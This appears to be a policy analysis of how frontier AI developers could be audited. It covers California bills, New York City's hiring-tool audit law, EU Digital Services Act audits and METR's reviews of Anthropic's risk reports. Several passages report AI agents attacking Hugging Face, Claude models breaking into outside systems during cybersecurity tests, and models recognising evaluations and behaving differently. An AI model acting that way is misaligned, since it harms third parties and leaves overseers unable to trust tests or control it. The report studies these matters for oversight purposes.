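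The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the past summer's losses of control, most of which SB 53 probably didn't cover. This change is more important than the shorter deadlines, because a company can't report an incident within an hour if it hasn't noticed it. The agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days.

The embedded evaluators would be the main change for the largest developers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, calls them auditors, but an auditor normally examines a past period and then writes a conclusion. A permanent evaluator would work more like a government inspector stationed at the company. Tamarind's yearly auditors learned of its access breach more than four months after it began. An embedded evaluator who could see the access logs might have noticed it the same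 week.

The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to compel disclosure of information about it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the office could suspend a model's training, use or release. The disclosure power might matter more often, given that OpenAI disclosed little in response to the Attorney General's subpoena after the Hugging Face attack.

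Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill, and Mowshowitz notes that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it. Congress could also override parts of it. For example, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would probably block the embedded evaluators, because they are a form of third-party verification, but apparently not the state's power to suspend models.

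### SB 27 and audits of computing power

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the reports. The requirement would apply to large frontier developers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

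The Office of Emergency Services could use the figures to slow a company down. It could limit the computing power used for frontier research and development, require that a minimum share go to risk mitigation, and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research.

Total computing use should be fairly easy to audit. Data centers keep records of which machines ran which jobs, and a verifier could compare those records with electricity use and the number of chips. Sorting the jobs into categories is much harder. Suppose a developer spends 4 percent of its computing power on risk mitigation and another 6 percent on training its models to follow instructions more faithfully, which it counts as product development. The state then requires 10 percent for risk mitigation. Models that follow instructions are safer in some ways and also sell better, so the company could relabel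 that training as risk mitigation and meet the minimum without doing anything new.

The verifier could confirm the 6 percent from the logs, but it would need a rule to decide which category the work belongs in. Without one, monthly verification would mostly confirm the totals without showing whether the work was classified correctly. The state could reduce this problem by defining the categories before it sets any minimum and by requiring companies to justify every change of category.

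### Who should choose and pay the checker

California now has a law that lets developers decide whether to hire their own auditors. A separate bill would have the state send evaluators to developers without needing their agreement.

Developers that choose their own auditors can pick firms that understand their systems and have secure facilities, and the state doesn't have to recruit scarce experts. Auditors also have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

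But the threat of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books, because the firm wanted to keep a profitable client. In 2000, it earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. A lenient auditor gains a little every year and is ruined only if a scandal breaks, and the people making the decision may reasonably expect to have retired by then. In AI, the scandal could also be a catastrophe, so ruining the auditor afterwards is a poor substitute for an honest audit.

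Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to their clients. Companies still pay for their audits, but a committee of independent directors rather than managers must choose the auditor. AB 1405 copies some of the rules on conflicts of interest, but California will not routinely inspect auditors, and the agency will investigate only after someone complains.

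The strongest argument for AB 1's approach is that an evaluator assigned by the state doesn't have to please the developer to keep the job. The developer can't replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one, or look for a lenient one before a risky launch. Having an evaluator at the company all year also makes it harder for the developer to hide a problem until an audit ends.

If AB 1 covered 15 companies and each needed three evaluators, California would have to find and hire 45 specialists whom the same companies might pay several times as much. Some would probably take the job in the hope of a later offer from the developer, which would give them a reason to be lenient. An evaluator who works around the same engineers for three years may also start to see things their way. A governor who wanted to keep AI companies in the state could have officials assign undemanding evaluators.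 Giving evaluators access to unreleased weights would increase the number of people spies could target.

Most of these problems have partial remedies. The state could move evaluators between companies every year or two and ban them from working for a developer they had recently overseen, as earlier versions of AB 1405 would have done for auditors. State-assigned evaluators seem better for models that could cause a catastrophe, provided that California pays enough to attract good people. A registered auditor chosen by the company is probably good enough for routine checks of whether the company published its documents on time.

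California could also have every large developer pay into a common fund for embedded evaluators, with the state, rather than the developers, assigning evaluators to companies. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York already plans to charge large developers for the office that will supervise them.

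## What happened under two earlier audit laws: New York City's hiring tools and Europe's large platforms

Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, so nobody has yet seen a frontier audit mandate in practice. The best available evidence comes from two older laws. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get independent bias audits of certain hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year, and the first reports came out in late 2024.

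The hiring law only loosely resembles frontier safety legislation. It applies to employers, most of which rent their software from vendors, and its auditors calculate ratios rather than assess risks. The DSA is a much closer match, because a small number of very large companies assess their own risks under open-ended duties, then choose and pay the auditors who check them. But it covers harms such as illegal content and counterfeit goods, which happen daily and leave plenty of evidence, while an auditor of catastrophic risk would mostly have to judge events that haven't happened.

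### How a bias audit works

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

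Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate (the share of its applicants that the tool advances) by the highest selection rate of any group. In the rules' example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

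Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

By the standards of AI law, these are precise criteria. The trouble lies in the definition of who needs an audit at all.

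### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

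Suppose two banks rent the same program for scoring résumés. The first bases 40 percent of its decision on the score and 30 percent each on experience and a written test, so it needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight, so it doesn't need one. Neither applicants nor researchers can see the weights. Many managers probably never write them down, which lets an employer decide afterwards that the score was just one factor among several.

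ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) reported that several of one lawyer's clients put their audits aside after the final rules changed a definition in April 2023.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits on the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. The researchers had trained them to act like job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections.

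They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, but only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The study can't show that the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also be hiding an audit, or have put it on a page that nobody could find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption because only the employer has the facts that decide which it is. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

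Some explanations for the low count are innocent. The students searched only about four months after enforcement began, and some employers may have let people make the real decisions, which the law arguably encourages. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. But the law's newness is a weaker explanation for later counts. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that ran until November 2024 and found reports from only 31 organizations, including some software vendors. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the search could find.

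There is also some evidence that employers withheld unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, though nobody outside these companies can know how many did so. An employer could see posting a bad ratio as riskier than withholding it. The ratio could help a plaintiff win a federal discrimination suit, whereas the city can fine an employer at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counting separately.

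### Problems in the audits that employers did post

Gerchick and colleagues analyzed 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine out of 386 ratios, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a few low ones can be spread over many audits. The later sample is also much larger.

Auditors had a lot of discretion even though the rules prescribed a formula. More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rules also allow test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one audit used a random number function to make up applicants' scores, so its results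 reflected the random numbers rather than the hiring tool.

The rules specify an exact formula, but Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### An audit of the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the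 department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer instead.

The 17 problems are evidence of how poorly the city checked, but not of what happened at employers that posted no audit, because all 32 companies came from lists of those known to have posted one. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, write that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a department that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence, since applicants usually can't know whether an employer needed an audit. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to fully investigate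 all the potential violations.

So weak enforcement may explain many of the missing audits. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department, with more money and staff, under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. If many more employers post audits in the next year or two while the definition stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a bigger problem than the definition.

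Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid an audit this way, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue rather than on how they use a model. Incident reports under California's SB 53 are more open to null compliance, because the developer decides what counts as an incident.

### The DSA's yearly audits

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, but neither article sets an acceptable level.

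Auditors check these duties alongside many concrete ones, such as confirming receipt when a user reports illegal content. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance. This is the higher of the two levels accountants use. Under the act's text, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an audit opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Either of the last two must come with recommendations and a timeframe for complying.

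The Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that it has until the end of December to comply. OpenAI will probably need a DSA auditor before it needs one in Illinois, though the DSA audit won't cover matters such as the security of unreleased model weights.

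### Platforms supplied the criteria

Every DSA audit report must state its criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what they thought each duty required. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY instead copied the text of the law and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. Facebook had decided, for instance, that acting without undue delay on certain complaints meant acting within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which triggered a 24-hour block.

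Publishing these figures was useful, and 72 hours isn't absurd. But if the platform defines the duty, the auditor is checking whether the platform did what it had decided to do. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

This affected what EY could find. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that this option didn't stay selected on Facebook and Instagram. EY didn't mention the problem, and none of its criteria would have caught it.

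On systemic risk, EY inspected how YouTube scored the likelihood and severity of each risk, but apparently did not assess the risks itself. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork. At least three recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, rather than judging whether a particular feature should have had one.

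Holznagel blames the auditors, who in his view can't assess compliance with a law without interpreting it. The auditors have some excuse, because under the EU's auditing rules they must base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. The duties were also new, and a firm that publishes its own reading of the law risks having the Commission contradict it. But FTI Consulting, which audited X, showed that an auditor could do more. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language, and it disclosed the benchmark it used.

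The Illinois law will put auditors in EY's position by having them check a framework that the developer wrote. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have a task closer to auditing compliance with Article 35.

### Failing overall but passing on systemic risk

In the first round, 18 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* explains that the 18 failed because they hadn't complied with every mandatory provision. Opinions on individual duties were much more favorable. The overall results below come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the percentages from KPMG (2026).

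| Opinions | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, per service | 18 negative; Wikipedia the exception | 19 negative, 1 positive, 1 positive with comments |
| All duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| All duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Systemic-risk duties, according to Albert | Mostly positive or positive with comments; negative only for X; no conclusion for four services | No conclusion for X where the Commission was investigating |

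Almost every service failed overall, but only X failed on systemic risk, where the act's duties are vaguest and arguably most important. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X may have been worse than its competitors, or FTI may have been stricter, since Holznagel and Albert both consider it more demanding than the other auditors. One case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

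KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA, describes the second-year figures as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but the second round also included four new services. The percentages add up to 100 each year, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds its opinion where an earlier auditor found a breach, the share of negative opinions falls even though compliance hasn't improved.

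### No conclusion where the Commission is investigating

The four services without a first-round conclusion on systemic risk were AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook alone, saying the Commission might have contrary evidence EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG recommends this approach in many cases, although it means auditors give no opinion where a regulator has found grounds for suspicion. Albert suspects the firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them, and Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the DSA.

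FTI gave its negative opinions on X despite an open investigation. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing that investigation among other reasons, and hired the accounting firm BDO for the second round. BDO, which belongs to the same industry group, withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU audit laws require it from time to time. But only X and AliExpress did so between the two rounds, and X could easily have predicted that BDO would say less than FTI.

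Illinois could have the same problem, because its act doesn't mention investigations. If the audit duty were already in force, OpenAI's auditor might cite California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in as a reason not to reach a conclusion.

### What regulators and researchers made of the reports

The Commission and national regulators have used the platforms' reports to identify the most common systemic risks, as Scott (2025) explains in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) and the Commission published their second survey of those risks in July. By the end of 2025, the Commission hadn't formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation.

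The Commission bases its fines on its own findings. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, while its systemic-risk investigation continued. It has also fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). AliExpress's first auditor had reached no conclusion on systemic risk.

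Researchers have mostly been disappointed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined 19 audit reports and found significant problems with how auditors verified transparency practices, which should be easier to check than systemic risk. The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round and concluded that outsiders can't tell whether platforms' measures work, because the reports contain no measurable outcomes. For example, a platform might report hiring 500 more moderators without showing whether users now see less illegal content.

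Platforms were still publishing the third round in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting its argument that site-wide age verification would push people towards less safe alternatives. The guidelines may have made it easier for an auditor to fail a client, but the choice of auditor may matter more, since FTI had already failed X on systemic risk before the guidelines existed.

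## Why safety duties for large models are hard to audit, and how drafters try to fix it

Even an independent and stubborn auditor would struggle to audit the developer of a large AI model. There is little agreement on how much risk is too much, test results depend on how the tester runs the test, and a finding can go out of date within weeks. The computing threshold that determines which models the laws cover may also exclude many that lawmakers meant to cover. Drafters can reduce all these problems, but some remedies depend on better science than anyone has yet.

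### No agreed line between safe and unsafe

An engineer can check a bridge's strength against a number in a building code, but no code gives an acceptable probability that a model will help someone make a pathogen. The state laws let each developer set and change its own danger thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Revising a threshold can be sensible, but an auditor comparing one year with the next would be comparing results judged against different thresholds.

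Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the focus on verification and auditing is premature. Companies' claims about losing control of their models are too high-level for anyone to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce far more evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, than check the claims companies make now.

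This criticism is strongest for loss-of-control risks. It hardly applies to a promise that only 40 engineers can access a model's weights, because an auditor could check that quickly.

### What a test result depends on

Unless a framework fixes the computing budget for testing, the company can choose its own result to some extent. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous if it completes half of 40 hacking tasks. Suppose also that the model completes 15 when the tester stops each attempt after $10 worth of computing, and 24 when the limit is $500. The company could honestly report either result, but only the second would trigger the safeguards. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

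Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and wanted more time. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

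A model may also behave differently outside the test. Volkswagen once programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. A model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. In March, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which are meant to show whether a model has harmful aims of its own. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

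Finally, the records may be incomplete. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August only because they were assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An auditor who sampled the original 141,000 would also have missed the fourth incident, so auditors need to check that the records are complete before reading them.

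### A yearly audit of models that change in weeks

In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the announcement largely invalidated a newly published analysis of Argon's safety documents.

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. An Illinois audit could easily take as long.

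Safeguards can also fail between audits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. A gap that long could start and end between two yearly audits.

### Models below the threshold

The three state laws cover only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026).

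Kaplan's figure covers both pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California's definition also includes those later stages, so the two numbers are comparable.

The statement covers "most" released models, which leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the company is probably still covered. But the main duties concern frontier models, which excludes any Claude model below the threshold. Under SB 53, Anthropic could release such a model without a transparency report, and a loss of control over it wouldn't count as a critical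 safety incident even if someone died. A rival whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models qualify. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations to train, but now thinks it may have been a quarter of that. An auditor with the training logs could determine the figure, but Illinois requires an audit only from companies already above the threshold, so a developer that wrongly placed itself below the threshold would never hire an auditor who could correct the mistake.

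The problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with about a third as many, which would put an equally capable model right at the 10^26 threshold.

Lawmakers have several alternatives:

- **A lower computing threshold.** California's proposed ASSURE Act would use 10^25, as the EU does. That would bring in more models for now, but efficiency gains would erode it too.
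- **Pretraining loss.** This measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies use it to set voluntary limits on their own progress. Kaplan objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.
- **Performance.** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call a system frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This is closest to what lawmakers care about, but somebody would have to rank the models, using the same imperfect tests.
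- **Spending.** A company's accounts are easier to check than its training runs.

The best option is probably to cover companies based on their spending and then apply the duties to all of a covered company's most capable models, however little computing each one took. A small developer with a highly effective new method would still not be covered, so a regulator should also be able to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

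### Why vague promises pay

The three state laws penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely. In a hypothetical year, two companies, Aster and Birch, each release five models. Aster promises to run 12 named tests before every release and runs 59 of the 60 required. Birch promises to test "as appropriate" and runs 20. Aster could owe $1 million, while Birch would owe nothing despite running about a third as many tests.

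Real companies face the same choice about how specific to make their frameworks. OpenAI's was specific enough for a watchdog to accuse the company of violating it over GPT-5.3-Codex, while xAI published a general one with little detail.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The closest available source is a critic's account of one company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints from Encode's Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the new framework contains no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally, and that the third version of the older policy drops a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't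 show that its models are safe enough.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and noted that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

If Calvin's description is right, the separate framework is what one would expect from the law's incentives. A company can limit itself to modest promises in the document covered by the penalties and keep its ambitious ones in another. The change to the older policy is weaker evidence of those incentives, because a company that has moved its legal commitments elsewhere has little reason to fear a fine for breaking the old ones. Competition could explain the change just as well.

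Some pressures, however, push companies to write specific plans. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, though they can put the detail in a document that only the AI Office reads in full. Employees need a plan specific enough to follow. Insurers and corporate customers may ask for specifics, and a company sued after an accident would want to show the court that it followed a detailed plan. A legislature that sees only vague frameworks may also write the details itself.

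These pressures have the most effect on companies that already care about safety or their reputation for it. The law matters most for companies that care about neither, and they will find a vague framework cheaper.

### Rewriting one promise

One real framework, which the NYU Stern researchers quoted in their work on Illinois, contains the commitment "we may also solicit external expert input". A testable version could read:

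> Before we first release a frontier model, two outside organizations will test the final version for biological-weapons risk. Neither may own shares in us or have earned more than 10 percent of its income from us in the past year. Each will have at least 20 business days and access to a version with minimal safeguards. Our chief safety officer will answer every written finding and sign the release decision before anyone outside the company can use the model.

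| What the auditor asks | Evidence for the original | Evidence for the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders take part? | Emails or invoices, though the company complies either way | Signed contracts with two organizations |
| Were they independent? | None needed | Shareholder records and the testers' accounts |
| Did they test the right model? | None needed | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
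| Did they have enough time and access? | None needed | Dated access logs, and settings showing which safeguards were off |
| Did anyone deal with the findings? | None needed | The findings, the replies and a signed decision, all dated before release |

An auditor could find the company compliant with the original without opening a file.

The precise version also has drawbacks. If engineers fix a dangerous fault the night before launch, the fingerprints no longer match and the company would have to wait another 20 business days, which gives it a reason to leave small faults alone. The best virology lab in the country might be disqualified because it earns 12 percent of its income from the company. A model with alarming new hacking skills would get no outside test, because the promise covers only biology. The company might also stop consulting anyone it hasn't promised to consult. The new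 wording doesn't require the testers to be competent, and the chief safety officer can release the model after only replying to their findings.

An exception clause would restore some of the lost flexibility. The chief safety officer could approve a departure from the rule by recording the reason before the release, and the auditor would read every entry. One exception a year is probably fine, but nine would suggest that the company no longer follows the rule.

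Newer promises could also be made easier to audit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access "comparable" to that of its own risk teams. An auditor could test whether the access was comparable if the company listed the systems involved and logged each request it refused.

### Four levels of assurance

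None of the state laws specifies how much confidence an audit should provide. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Several of its many authors work for organizations that already assess models or companies, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could benefit if audits become common.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
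|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mostly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader checks that take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
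| AAL-4 | Enough assurance to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The last row means that unless the methods improve quickly, an Illinois auditor in 2028 could do everything right and still be unable to rule out that the company had fooled it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company divides its computing power, with more access for higher levels of assurance. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarize material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then have to check the software.

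They also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company chose. Europe's platform audits suffered badly because they lacked this. It is a good principle for judging whether safeguards are adequate, but it fits awkwardly with the state laws, which penalize companies for breaking their own promises rather than for failing to meet an auditor's criteria.

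### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest public equivalent to an audit of a frontier developer's safety claims. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

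The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews as well as the report.

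The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

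Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion but did not accept that the company had proved it. An accountant in that position would probably have to report that there wasn't enough evidence for an opinion. A headline that METR agreed the risk was low would be accurate but would omit most of the reviewers' findings. A reassurance that depends on models being too weak to do much harm also stops being valid as they get stronger.

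In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict, agreeing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

Better access helped, but less than one might hope. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work, and that it would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

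METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with this access, the reviewers could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

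Readers of the companion study could check less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the important ones, which is better than disclosing nothing. But the deeper a reviewer looks, the more of its findings the public may have to take on trust, which makes the reviewer's independence more important.

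### Minimum content and technical standards

Regulators can weaken the incentive to write vague frameworks by setting minimum content for them, as the FRONTIER Act would. The most useful requirement might be that every commitment name who must act, by when, and which record will show that they did. This would rule out promises like Birch's to test "as appropriate".

Companies would then look for promises that are easy to keep. If a rule required a limit on how many people may access a model's weights but let each company choose the number, a company could write 5,000. Regulators therefore have to set some of the specific requirements themselves. They should probably begin with security, record-keeping and the time that testers get, because other industries have experience with all three.

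Technical standards bodies can gather engineers to work out details that legislators can't. But the experts who write technical standards often work for the companies that will have to meet them, and the process can take years. Cotra thinks the industry still lacks the basic facts needed for a serious discussion of safety standards, such as what each company does about loss of control and how well it works. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a nonprofit to oversee auditors, modeled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

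That is a good reason to begin with standards for reporting tests. Companies could disclose the computing budget, the number of attempts, the exact version tested and any sign that the model recognized the test. They could agree on these disclosures even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### Structured safety arguments

A developer can also set out its whole argument for safety as a chain of numbered claims with evidence for each, which is often called a safety case. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report works this way. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, each that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and tests of their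 alignment.

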